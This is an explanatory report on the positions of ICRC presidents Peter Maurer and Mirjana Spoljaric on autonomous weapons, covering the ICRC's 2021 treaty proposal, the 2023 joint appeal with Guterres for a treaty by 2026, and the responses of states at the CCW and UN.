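# What Red Cross Presidents Peter Maurer and Mirjana Spoljaric Have Said About Autonomous Weapons

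## The Red Cross, its president and the debate on autonomous weapons before 2021

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Navies already rely on a few such weapons to shoot down incoming missiles, and armed forces are interested in using them much more widely. Since 2021, two successive presidents of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Peter Maurer and Mirjana Spoljaric, have asked governments for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. Governments have discussed the matter in Geneva since 2014, and a conference there in November 2026 ended without opening treaty negotiations.

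### The ICRC and its president

The ICRC was founded in 1863 and has its headquarters in Geneva. It is legally an association under the Swiss Civil Code, but it has a status equivalent to that of an international organisation. It has about 17,000 employees in 90 countries and an Assembly of 15 to 25 Swiss citizens, who choose their own new members. It aids people caught up in wars and promotes international humanitarian law, which limits how parties to a conflict may fight and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. The core of that law is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which bind every state and, together with later protocols, give the ICRC its mandate.

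The ICRC's role includes proposing new law. The *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2017) charge it with preparing "any development" of humanitarian law, and it has done such work almost since it was founded. According to the ICRC's *Our mandate and mission*, states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864 on its initiative. But only states can adopt a treaty, and the ICRC cannot make any of them join.

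Part of the ICRC's influence comes from its neutrality. It takes no side in armed conflicts or political disputes, because it has to reach people at the front line whoever controls the territory. Governments therefore have less reason to suspect that an arms-control proposal is a bid for advantage when it comes from the ICRC than when it comes from a rival. Neutrality also affects how the ICRC's presidents speak. *Remarks by ICRC President Peter Maurer at the UN General Assembly* (2019) mentions the flattened cities of Aleppo, Taiz and Mosul without naming any of the forces that had fought over them.

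The ICRC had also worked on earlier weapons treaties. In Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, published when Maurer presented the treaty proposal in May 2021, Frank Sauer of the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich said that the organisation's stance had greatly affected the prohibitions on blinding laser weapons and anti-personnel mines. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected many states to follow the ICRC's lead on autonomous weapons too. But lasers and mines were easier to prohibit than autonomy because of how autonomous weapons are defined.

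The president has primary responsibility for the ICRC's external relations and chairs the Assembly, which makes the organisation's policy. Under the ICRC's statutes, the president's commitments bind the whole organisation, so a presidential speech on autonomous weapons is more than a personal opinion. Maurer was president from July 2012 to September 2022, having previously been Switzerland's ambassador to the United Nations in New York and then its state secretary for foreign affairs. Spoljaric succeeded him on 1 October 2022, and the Assembly re-elected her in February 2026 for a second four-year term (ICRC, 2026). She had headed the Swiss foreign ministry's division for the UN and other international organisations before becoming an assistant secretary-general at the UN Development Programme.

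### What makes a weapon autonomous

A person launches an autonomous weapon or switches it on. Sensors then collect data about the surroundings, and software compares the data with a target profile, a generalised pattern of sensor readings that represents the kind of thing the user wants to hit. Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser at the ICRC, gives the shape of a military vehicle and the movement of a person as examples in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. When something matches the profile, the weapon strikes it. The user decides what sort of thing will trigger the weapon, but does not choose the particular object or the exact time and place of the strike.

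The defence of warships is the usual example. A ship's crew puts a system such as the American Phalanx gun into automatic mode, its sensors detect a missile closing on the ship, and the gun fires. Nobody picks out that missile and orders the gun to fire. Few people object to this use, because a missile in flight is never a civilian object, there are seldom civilians close to a warship at sea, the system runs in this mode for short periods, and an operator watches it and can turn it off. In its position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2021) found similar limits on most of the other autonomous weapons then in use, including systems that protect tanks from incoming munitions and loitering weapons that attack radars. It knew of none in use against people except anti-personnel mines, which it counts as crude autonomous weapons because the victim sets off the explosion, at a time that the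 person who laid the mine did not choose.

Remotely piloted drones are often confused with autonomous weapons in news reports. Armed drones are now central to many military operations, according to the ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) on the subject. A drone may fly and navigate by itself, but the ICRC does not consider it an autonomous weapon so long as a human operator selects the specific target and fires.

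Autonomy differs from mines and blinding lasers as a subject for a treaty. A mine is a distinct object that a treaty can name and an army can destroy, whereas autonomy is a way of applying force that an army can add to many kinds of weapon. The ICRC judged that a software upgrade, or merely a change of doctrine, would be enough to convert many existing remote-controlled systems into autonomous weapons. Its example was the "sentry guns" at certain borders and military bases, which already picked out human targets by themselves. As far as the ICRC knew, a person still had to authorise each use of force, but manufacturers had offered versions that didn't need this authorisation.

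AI that only advises a commander also falls outside the definition, because a person still decides whether to attack. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI calls these tools decision-support systems. Militaries use them to process large amounts of data and assist human decisions. The ICRC worries about these systems too, because people may rely too heavily on their output, and an officer who approves every suggestion without thinking adds little judgement. But it treats them as a separate problem, and the treaty its presidents have asked for concerns weapons that select and strike targets.

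No treaty contains the ICRC's definition. By March 2026 the ICRC (2026) could describe it as a view that many states and other actors shared, though not all did.

### What the law asks of an attacker

No rule of humanitarian law deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the presidents' legal argument starts from older rules that apply to all weapons. Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objects, not at civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to limit that harm, which can mean calling off the attack. Nobody may attack soldiers who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight because they are wounded, surrendering or captured.

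All of these duties depend on circumstances. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a question-and-answer sheet from the early years of the debate, points out that armed people include police officers and hunters, whom the law protects from direct attack. People also surrender and react to wounds in very different ways, so it is hard to see what pattern of sensor data would cover them all. A civilian car becomes a lawful target if enemy forces use it for military action and stops being one when they give it up, while an identical car beside it may have been civilian all along. Proportionality also requires a judgement about how much civilian harm a given military gain could justify.

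These judgements are harder when a commander has to make them at the launch of an autonomous weapon, for strikes that will come later. The longer the weapon runs and the wider the area it covers, the more likely it is that a soldier has surrendered or a bus has driven in since launch. This is a constant problem for the commander of a weapon searching a town for vehicles, but hardly one for the warship's crew, since the missile will be just as lawful a target ten seconds later.

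The duties bind people, and the ICRC firmly holds that a weapon's users must fulfil them because a machine cannot. To assign blame for a suspected war crime, investigators normally look to the person who fired and the officer who gave the order. Davison asks who would be able to explain why an autonomous weapon had hit a civilian bus.

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that machines could act more cautiously and accurately than humans, and so spare civilians. The ICRC rejects that comparison. It would instead compare people who use weapons against targets they choose with people who use weapons against targets they do not specifically choose, and the second group knows less about what it will hit. The ICRC seems right about that difference in knowledge, but the difference does not show how many civilians would die in each case. On that question, the ICRC argues from how the weapons function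 and gives no casualty figures. Its argument is strongest for weapons aimed at people in crowded places and much weaker for a gun that shoots at missiles.

### How states decide in Geneva

Governments, which could turn these concerns into law, have mostly discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose full title refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". The convention's prohibitions and restrictions are in separate protocols, each covering a type of weapon such as mines or blinding lasers. A state can join the convention without joining every protocol. Rules on autonomous weapons could become another protocol.

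The member states held informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, though the ICRC attends and speaks. The group can discuss, draft and recommend, but states need a negotiating mandate to start negotiating a protocol. This is a formal decision that the member states take together at their annual meeting or at a Review Conference, a larger meeting they hold about every five years. The sixth Review Conference took place in December 2021 and the seventh in November 2026.

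The member states take such decisions by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. A single government can therefore block a negotiating mandate or a sentence in a report, however many others want it. The rule has the advantage that the major military powers take part, knowing that nobody can outvote them, but it also leads to slow progress and vague language. In 2019 the states adopted eleven guiding principles and agreed to work towards recommendations on "aspects of the normative and operational framework", which left open whether there would be a treaty.

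States have bypassed the rule before. The CCW's protocol on mines regulates anti-personnel mines without banning them altogether. Supporters of a ban negotiated one outside the CCW, in a separate 1997 convention that the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

### The ICRC's line from 2011 to 2020

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons in public in 2011. In March 2014 it brought experts together to discuss the technical, military, legal and humanitarian questions. It presented the highlights that May in *Autonomous weapons* (2014), its statement to the first CCW meeting on the subject. Campaigners were already demanding a ban or a moratorium. The ICRC wrote in a question-and-answer sheet that it had "not joined these calls for now", and it asked states to ensure that nobody used such weapons unless compliance with humanitarian law could be guaranteed.

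From 2015 the ICRC went further and urged states to set internationally agreed limits. It held another expert meeting in March 2016, and over the next two years it began to develop the two prohibitions it would propose in 2021, on weapons with unpredictable effects and on weapons that target people. In a 2017 statement to the Group of Governmental Experts, it warned that machine-learning software in targeting would raise fundamental legal concerns, to the extent that its functioning and results were inherently unpredictable. The ICRC's report of April 2018, which drew on a small round-table on ethics held in August 2017, suggested that ethical concerns might "perhaps" rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons altogether. The ICRC kept that qualification until 2021.

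By this time, most governments agreed that humans had to keep some control over the use of force, but they disagreed on how much and on whether to call it "meaningful", "appropriate" or something else. In November 2018, Maurer argued in *Autonomous weapons*, an ICRC news release for the annual CCW meeting, that since everyone accepted human control, "we need limits on autonomy", and states now had to determine the level of control that law and ethics required. The ICRC wanted the expert group's next mandate to address this question. It asked how closely a person must supervise a weapon, with the ability to switch it off, how predictable and reliable the weapon must be, and what limits should apply to its targets, surroundings, movement and operating time.

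Maurer returned to the subject in 2019, at the UN General Assembly event for the seventieth anniversary of the Geneva Conventions. He spoke first about urban warfare, having just issued a joint appeal with the UN Secretary-General against the use of explosive weapons with wide-area effects in towns. Spoljaric would later make a joint appeal with the Secretary-General on autonomous weapons. On new technologies, Maurer asked whether people wanted life-and-death decisions "to be delegated to software, algorithms, machines", and said that surveys regularly showed significant public opposition, though he gave no figures. He spoke of "a critical moment", but asked states only for open dialogue with the ICRC on how the existing law applied.

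The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a paper for the expert group, drew on a further meeting of specialists in June 2018 about the technical side of human control. In June 2020 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published a joint report on what human control would mean in practice, including limits on the weapons' targets, the duration and area of their use, and the situations in which armed forces could use them. By then the ICRC had a fairly full idea of the limits it wanted, but by its own account it left open until May 2021 whether they should be binding law, policy standards or shared good practice.

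## Maurer presents the ICRC's treaty proposal, 2021 to 2022

On 12 May 2021 Maurer told diplomats in a virtual briefing that the ICRC now wanted binding law. He made three recommendations on what the rules should contain, and the ICRC sent out a longer position paper immediately afterwards, where it called the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, due in December, a key moment for states to respond.

### The argument of the briefing

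In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Maurer began with autonomous weapons already in service, such as warships' defences against missiles, and raised no objection to them. He was concerned about growing military interest in weapons that would attack more kinds of target, over larger areas and for longer, even in towns.

Maurer asked his audience to imagine a weapon whose sensor responds to civilian buses because they are shaped like army transport vehicles. It starts striking every bus over a wide area, and the user cannot switch it off. He cited no real incident like this, but autonomy changes the scale of such a mistake. A gunner who destroys one bus by mistake may notice the error before firing again, whereas a weapon with a bad target profile repeats the error each time a bus comes within range.

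Maurer also warned that a conflict could escalate if people had no time or means to turn a weapon off before it was too late. The ICRC's position paper linked this danger to speed, one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons. Maurer then asked how anyone would spare injured soldiers "when there is no one there to recognize they are hors de combat".

Maurer said most people could agree that an algorithm should not determine who lives or dies, and that human life "must not be reduced to sensor data and machine calculations". This ethical objection would apply even to a drone that never confused a soldier with a civilian. The ICRC acknowledged that people who hold this view do not always specify whether they would rule out every autonomous weapon, every one that endangers people, or only those that target people directly.

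Maurer described the loss of human control as gradual. He said armies wanted faster attacks and were deploying more armed robots, and he saw a distinct risk that human judgement would wear away "to a point that is unacceptable". He called new rules urgent because the weapons were developing quickly, but he set no date for a treaty and said much work remained to build a shared understanding of what to do.

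### The three recommendations

Maurer asked states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to regulate all the others.

The ICRC counts a weapon as unpredictable if its design or use prevents people from "sufficiently" understanding, predicting and explaining its effects. The definition needs a threshold because no user of an autonomous weapon knows exactly what it will hit and when. The legal reason for the prohibition is that customary law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, which nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A commander who cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot limit its effects or explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person. Machine learning makes this worse because people struggle to see how the software reaches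 its results, even in a simple environment. Some software could also change its targeting parameters during use, so the weapon in the field would differ somewhat from the one a military lawyer approved.

The ICRC gave legal and ethical reasons for prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons to target people. It found it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, because no target profile can reliably exclude the people whom the law protects. Its ethical case concerned human agency, moral responsibility and the dignity of the people targeted. A soldier may decide not to shoot even when the law would allow it, and the ICRC argued that handing the decision to a machine removes this possibility. It cited the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines as a precedent for prohibiting weapons triggered by a person's presence.

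The ICRC's *Recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference of the Convention CCW*, a working paper from November 2021, specifies that this prohibition covers only force used against persons "directly as opposed to against objects". A weapon that destroys a tank with its crew inside would fall outside it. This exclusion makes the rule easier for armies to accept but harder to defend ethically, because the crew also die after a machine has matched sensor data to a profile. The ICRC responds that the ethical concerns apply to every autonomous weapon that endangers people and are most acute when people are the target.

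For the remaining weapons, Maurer proposed four kinds of limit:

- **Targets.** States could confine the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and incoming missiles, because the legal status of these objects seldom changes during an attack.
- **Duration, area and scale.** A short operation over a small area, with few strikes, lets the user foresee the effects of a particular attack.
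- **Situations.** States could allow the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, for example on the high seas away from shipping lanes.
- **Human supervision.** A person must be able to supervise the weapon effectively, and to intervene and deactivate it in time.

The ICRC took these limits from existing military practice, so they would restrict little of what armies were already doing, but more of what they hoped to do. Supporters of autonomy want weapons that can continue an attack after an enemy has jammed the radio link, or that can operate in swarms without an operator for each one. Both capabilities are difficult to reconcile with a duty to intervene in time. Defense One reported that General John Murray, the head of US Army Futures Command, had said in January 2021 that a human might have to make the first decision when defending against a swarm, but that he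 was "not sure any human can keep up" after that.

### Three weapons under the proposed rules

A warship's anti-missile gun would remain lawful because neither prohibition covers it. On the open sea, the four limits would hardly change how the crew use it. In a busy port, the crew would probably have to keep civilian vessels and aircraft out of range or leave the automatic mode off.

The result is different for a small armed quadcopter with facial recognition, which the ICRC listed among the systems that could become autonomous weapons. The treaty would prohibit a soldier from releasing one to find and kill anyone whose face matches a stored set, regardless of how accurate the software was or how limited the flying time and area were. If an operator instead watched the video, chose a person and fired, the quadcopter would not count as an autonomous weapon, and only the older rules on attacks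 would apply.

A drone that attacks armoured personnel carriers is a harder case. It targets objects, so the prohibition on targeting people doesn't apply, even though soldiers ride inside. A commander could plausibly use it within the limits for an hour over empty desert, with an operator watching. Over a town, it could encounter the buses Maurer mentioned. The ICRC's example of a limit on situations would keep the drone out of the town altogether, but Maurer offered that limit for states to discuss, with the exact wording still to be decided.

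### Whether existing law is enough

Humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, so some states concluded that a new treaty was unnecessary. In a September 2021 working paper, *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, Russia called the existing law "sufficient" and opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium. It argued that autonomy could reduce harm caused by an operator's errors or mental state. It also rejected the idea that principles of humanity and public conscience could by themselves justify prohibiting a weapon.

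Russia accepted that humans must keep control of these weapons, but wanted each state to choose the form of control. It also agreed that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make the weapons more predictable and help users obey the law. These are close to the limits that Maurer proposed. But Russia refused an international obligation to adopt them, and it had not changed its mind by April 2026, according to Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026). Mako points out that Russian operators have deliberately attacked civilians in Ukraine with drones under real-time human control. This undermines Russia's claim that better technology leads to better compliance. The attacks also weaken the case for treating human control as a sufficient safeguard, though the ICRC asks for it alongside the duty to obey the law.

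Maurer had replied in May that new rules were needed to clarify how existing law constrains autonomous weapons and to supplement that law, including on ethical questions.

The case for clarification is strong, because states disagreed about what the existing law required. Bruun describes the expert group's 2021 split in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC argued that the law requires value judgements that nobody can delegate to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks might improve compliance. A prohibition on unpredictable weapons would mostly clarify existing law, since the ICRC thinks it already forbids the worst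 of them. The prohibition on targeting people would add more to the law and relies more on ethics, so Russia's objection about conscience matters most there.

Maurer also cited as precedents the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced certain exploding bullets, and the prohibition of blinding laser weapons more than a century later. He used them to show that states have regularly made specific rules for new weapons, sometimes before the weapons have caused suffering on a large scale. The laser prohibition is the closer parallel because states adopted it when they already had the Geneva Conventions and general rules on weapons, whereas in 1868 there was very little humanitarian law to supplement. But exploding bullets and blinding lasers are particular devices that cause particular injuries, so neither precedent shows that states can define autonomy as clearly.

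Maurer said it was up to states to decide whether to adopt new rules and what to put in them, and he invited comments so that the ICRC could refine its proposals. He also said that a political declaration, common policy standards or guidance on good practice could complement a treaty. The recommendations, he said, would not stop armies from using digital technology to make weapons more precise or to help people make decisions.

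### How campaigners and experts received the proposal

The day after the briefing, Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the news in an article titled *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban*. The article opened by reporting that the ICRC wanted governments to ban "fully autonomous weapons", but later mentioned rules that would "prohibit and regulate". Brian Cox of Cornell Law School, a critic, also used the word "ban" in the title of his reply, *In Backing Future Autonomous Weapons Ban, the ICRC Appears Intent on Repeating Past Mistakes*.

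"Ban" is accurate for the two prohibited categories but misleading for the proposal as a whole. Part of the confusion comes from differing definitions. Human Rights Watch uses "killer robots" for weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, which excludes a well-supervised anti-missile gun. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons includes the gun, and Maurer would allow it. Defense One's headline, which referred to "more limits", described his proposal more accurately.

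Article 36, a British disarmament group, was more interested in the combination of prohibitions and regulations. Its *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* noted that an ethics committee of the French defence ministry had recently used a similar structure with different rules. The group hoped that a shared structure would help states that had been "talking past each other" for years. Frank Sauer called the announcement "potentially game-changing". Paul Scharre told Defense One that the ICRC's position was nuanced and drew on both the campaigners' views and the American emphasis on existing law. He expected the debate to move on to definitions, such as what makes a weapon "unpredictable".

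Both campaign groups also drew attention to a UN report on Libya, which bears on the ICRC's statement that it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people apart from mines. Article 36 quoted a UN panel's report that retreating forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2. The panel wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The passage reports this capability but does not establish that a Kargu-2 picked out and struck a person by itself, so it does not refute the ICRC's statement, though it did make such an attack seem closer.

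### The Sixth Review Conference

The expert group met for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any previous year, to prepare recommendations for the conference. Support grew for combining prohibitions with regulations, but members disagreed about the specific limits the ICRC proposed. Bruun records that Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines favoured allowing autonomous weapons to target only military objects, never people, while France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that this was legally feasible. Russia and the United States were therefore not the only states with doubts.

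Most delegations also wanted "human control" as the standard, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those who opposed the term. In early December the American official Josh Dorosin rejected a binding instrument and proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, according to NDTV's *US Rejects Killer Robots Agreement, Proposes Code of Conduct at UN*. Russia wanted only to renew the group's 2019 mandate. The session ended on 8 December with no recommendation on next steps.

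Maurer recorded his statement to the conference two days later. In *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*, Maurer (2021) repeated the recommendations from May. He also urged states to commit to the prohibitions and limits, "together with a decision to start negotiations" on a new instrument. The ICRC's November working paper had suggested a new CCW protocol.

He spoke with more urgency than he had in May, saying that "prompt and decisive action is needed now" and warning that states might act too late to prevent the loss of human control over life-and-death decisions. He cited plans to target people, especially in towns and with less supervision. He said human control had to be meaningful and sufficient for people to carry out their legal obligations and assume their ethical responsibilities, which leaves open how much an operator must see or do. Maurer quoted the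 St Petersburg Declaration's principle that "the necessities of war ought to yield to the requirements of humanity". He again gave no date for a treaty. An ICRC president first gave one, 2026, in the joint appeal of 2023.

On 17 December the conference ended without opening negotiations. Its decision, which the Group of Governmental Experts (2022) reproduced in its next report, gave the group ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". According to Bruun, most delegations had wanted 15 or 20 days. The group was to take into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols and "other options". The mention of protocols could give some encouragement to states that wanted a treaty, but the decision did not oblige anyone to negotiate one.

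Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing a majority from opening negotiations. It named 40 countries that had called for new law, including China, which wanted to prohibit only the use of the weapons. The CCW had 125 member states, so the claim of a majority depends on also counting dozens of others that had supported the goal through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement. Sixteen states, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, declared jointly that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". According to Klare's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (2022), Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they were willing to seek a treaty outside the CCW. One possibility was the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote.

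### The ICRC's response in 2022

The conference's decision did not change what the ICRC was asking for. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapon systems* (2022) describes an exchange at a Red Cross workshop in February 2022. One national society asked whether non-binding measures deserved more attention, since some of the states developing autonomous weapons might stay out of treaty talks. The panellists answered that such measures could not replace binding rules, and that widely accepted treaties also influence states that do not join them at first. This was a reasonable answer, but a treaty's influence on states outside it is weaker than an obligation.

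The expert group met again from 7 to 11 March 2022. (The ICRC's web page dates its statement to 2021, but the statement mentions the new mandate and describes the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration as 154 years old, so it must be from 2022.) The ICRC complained of "a lack of clarity" in the mandate but remained confident that states would find a way to start negotiations. It also answered the argument that there was too little evidence of harm to justify new rules, saying that mines had already shown the danger of weapons that strike without the user choosing the specific target, and that states had responded with increasingly strict law. The comparison supports taking precautions, though it is weaker for a supervised weapon that runs for a few minutes, because mines are left unwatched.

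By May the ICRC was more openly critical. In *Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2022), a progress report to the wider Red Cross movement, it called the decisions of late 2021 "missed opportunities" for concrete steps towards binding rules, though it noted that most states supported action.

Eleven states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, submitted a draft protocol to the Group of Governmental Experts that year. At the end of its July session, the group listed binding instruments among several options, alongside the view that states needed no further legal measures, and recommended that its work continue. The ICRC regretted that the conclusions neither acknowledged the specific challenges of autonomous weapons nor gave direction on addressing them. Two months before Maurer left office, the ICRC again asked states to adopt the two prohibitions and restrict all other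 autonomous weapons, and called for "immediate, concrete steps" towards negotiations.

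## Spoljaric and the call for a treaty by 2026, 2023 to 2025

Spoljaric kept Maurer's proposal. Spoljaric (2023) spoke about it on 26 April 2023 at a conference on autonomous weapons organised by Luxembourg's Directorate of Defence at the University of Luxembourg. In her speech, *Risks from the unconstrained use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict are stark*, she called for political leadership to negotiate and adopt a binding instrument, and urged other European governments to make it a priority, as Luxembourg had. She did not state the two prohibitions or name a date.

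Spoljaric said the ICRC does not call for new binding rules "often, or lightly". She could point to more support from states than Maurer had in 2021. Seventy states made a joint statement at the UN General Assembly in October 2022, and 33 Latin American and Caribbean states endorsed a communiqué in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023.

Her main example was the loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area before it strikes. As far as the ICRC knew, human operators still chose the targets for most of these weapons, but some militaries and manufacturers had said they intended to let the weapons strike autonomously. Spoljaric also added to the ICRC's comparison with landmines by noting that a person who lays a mine at least knows where it will explode, whereas the user of a mobile autonomous weapon may not. Limits on the area of use would reduce this difference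 but not remove it.

Spoljaric said the loss of human control endangers combatants as well as civilians, because the people who plan an attack must be able to anticipate and limit its effects.

### The joint appeal of October 2023

On 5 October 2023 Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres jointly urged "world leaders" to launch negotiations on a binding treaty and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026" (ICRC, *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the ICRC*). They credited the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the General Assembly with laying the foundation but did not say where states should negotiate, which left room for a forum where a single government could not block the talks.

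The appeal was urgent but not despairing. Guterres and Spoljaric cited growing reports that armed forces were testing and using autonomous weapons, and said that the scientists and industry leaders behind the technology were "sounding the alarm". They also warned that weapons which seem to reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians may make governments more willing to fight. That warning is about how wars start, which is closer to the Secretary-General's usual concerns than to those of the ICRC, which deals mainly with how people fight them.

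They wrote that people must retain human control "in life and death decisions", but did not define human control. They called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross".

The appeal follows the ICRC's 2021 position in substance, but some of its wording is looser. The ICRC's definition of unpredictable weapons set a threshold with the word "sufficiently", while Guterres and Spoljaric referred simply to effects that "cannot be predicted". Their example was a weapon controlled by machine learning, which they called "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". Taken literally, this would rule out any such weapon, including an anti-missile gun with a trained image classifier. The phrase also describes machine learning poorly. Training adjusts the numerical parameters of a program that engineers have designed, and the engineers can freeze those parameters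 before anyone uses the weapon. The software's behaviour may still be hard to explain, which was the ICRC's original complaint.

The wording on people is also ambiguous. Guterres and Spoljaric wanted the law to prohibit "machines with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement". An autonomous drone that destroys an armoured personnel carrier kills the people inside, but the 2021 position would only restrict it because its target is an object. The appeal doesn't make clear whether such a drone would be prohibited or only restricted.

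For all other autonomous weapons, they asked for the limits that Maurer had listed. They left out the ICRC's suggestions that states use the weapons only against objects that are military by nature and only in places without civilians. A short appeal has little room for such detail, but these were the limits in the proposal that would most clearly keep autonomous weapons out of towns.

### Where the date came from

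The 2026 deadline came from Guterres, who recommended that member states conclude a binding instrument on autonomous weapons "by 2026" in *A New Agenda for Peace*, his policy brief on international security, which the United Nations published in July 2023. He gave no reason for choosing that year. He also gave the date to the Security Council on 18 July, in a debate that UNA-UK's *UN Security Council holds first ever debate on AI, peace and security* (2023) describes as the council's first on AI. Space War reported the deadline as the end of 2026.

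The appeal's sentence about machines with the "power and discretion" to take lives also comes from the brief, where Guterres called such machines "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". But the ban he proposed there differs from the ICRC's. He wanted to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work "without human control or oversight" and that nobody can use lawfully under humanitarian law, and to regulate the rest. If a weapon must meet both conditions to be banned, the ban would cover only weapons whose use is already illegal.

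Guterres's formula depends mostly on the human role, whereas the ICRC's two prohibitions depend on predictability and the type of target. Suppose a soldier releases a quadcopter to find and kill people by facial recognition, while an operator watches and can call it off. The ICRC would prohibit this because the quadcopter targets people. Under Guterres's formula, a government could argue that the weapon is legal because the operator's presence counts as oversight.

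Guterres kept to his own formula after the joint appeal. In New York in May 2025 he said there was "no place for lethal autonomous weapon systems in our world", according to Global Issues' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025), which defined them as machines that can kill without human oversight. He and Spoljaric campaigned together despite this difference because both wanted a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions, but negotiators would have to choose between the two tests.

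### Vienna, April 2024

Spoljaric spoke on a panel with foreign ministers at a conference that the Austrian government held in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. In *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric to the 'Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems'* (Spoljaric, 2024), she repeated the 2026 deadline and stated the two prohibitions more clearly than the joint appeal had. She said that states must prohibit autonomous weapons that target humans "directly" and those that are unpredictable. The first prohibition restored the distinction between a weapon aimed at a soldier and one aimed at a vehicle.

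She now cited allegations that forces had used autonomous weapons in current conflicts. She said the reports were "difficult to verify definitively" but indicated a disturbing trend towards more complex technology and wider use. She handled this weak evidence carefully. Later information supports the trend better than it supports any claim that these weapons were often used to attack people. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a legal paper from October 2025, found that, apart from mines, armies still generally used autonomous weapons only against military objects, almost always with an operator supervising in real time. But it also noted growing investment in swarms and in "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions.

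Spoljaric used the rule of proportionality to explain the need for human control. She asked how a user could judge that an attack would not cause excessive civilian harm without knowing exactly what the weapon would strike, where, or when. She also warned that states and armed groups could obtain the technology, and that weapons might be diverted to people who would use them to break the law.

To those who doubted that a treaty would achieve much, she replied that states had adopted seven new treaties of humanitarian law in three decades, and that these had influenced governments and arms manufacturers even when some states had not joined. The convention against anti-personnel mines is good evidence for this. Mine casualties fell by more than 75 per cent from their peak in the late 1990s, according to the ICRC's working paper *United Nations General Assembly First Committee on Disarmament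 and International Security* (2025). In the same paper, the ICRC regrets that some states have since decided to withdraw from the conventions on mines and cluster munitions as their security worsened.

Spoljaric repeated the deadline on 1 June 2024 at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference in Singapore. She also said that panellists overuse terms such as "critical juncture", which she had used in Luxembourg and Vienna.

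### New York, May 2025

On 12 May 2025 Spoljaric and Guterres opened UN consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Delegates from 96 states took part in the two-day meeting, the first on the subject that the UN had held at its headquarters under a General Assembly mandate. In *Preserving human control over the use of force*, Spoljaric (2025) recalled the joint appeal but did not mention its 2026 deadline. She asked states to think about how to start negotiations "in the United Nations, in the CCW, and in other settings" because, she said, "I don't think we have more time to lose".

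She gave no reason for the omission. The deadline had become hard to defend, since 2026 was about seven months away and no negotiations were under way. But the ICRC restated the deadline in the October working paper.

Instead of giving the date, she explained the urgency by pointing to the technology. She said it was moving "at lightning speed" and that the window to regulate autonomous weapons before their use became widespread was "rapidly shrinking". This is less exact than naming a year, and it sets no point at which governments will have failed.

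Her argument had also broadened. In her three-minute statement she asked, but did not answer, what would happen if autonomous weapons spread to armed groups, what this would mean for human rights, and what risks the weapons would bring in law enforcement. The question about policing matters for the design of a treaty because humanitarian law governs armed conflict, while a police force that used an autonomous weapon against a crowd in peacetime would have to obey human rights law, under which officers may kill only to protect life. A treaty confined to war would not cover such police use. Spoljaric wanted humans to keep control of life-and-death decisions "whatever the context".

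### What states did

In November 2023, about six weeks after the joint appeal, the CCW's members had given the Group of Governmental Experts until the end of 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". A government could therefore take part without accepting that the result should be binding. The schedule was also hard to reconcile with the appeal's call for a treaty by 2026, since the group could spend all of that time preparing for negotiations.

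Meanwhile, the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted three resolutions titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Such resolutions are not legally binding on states.

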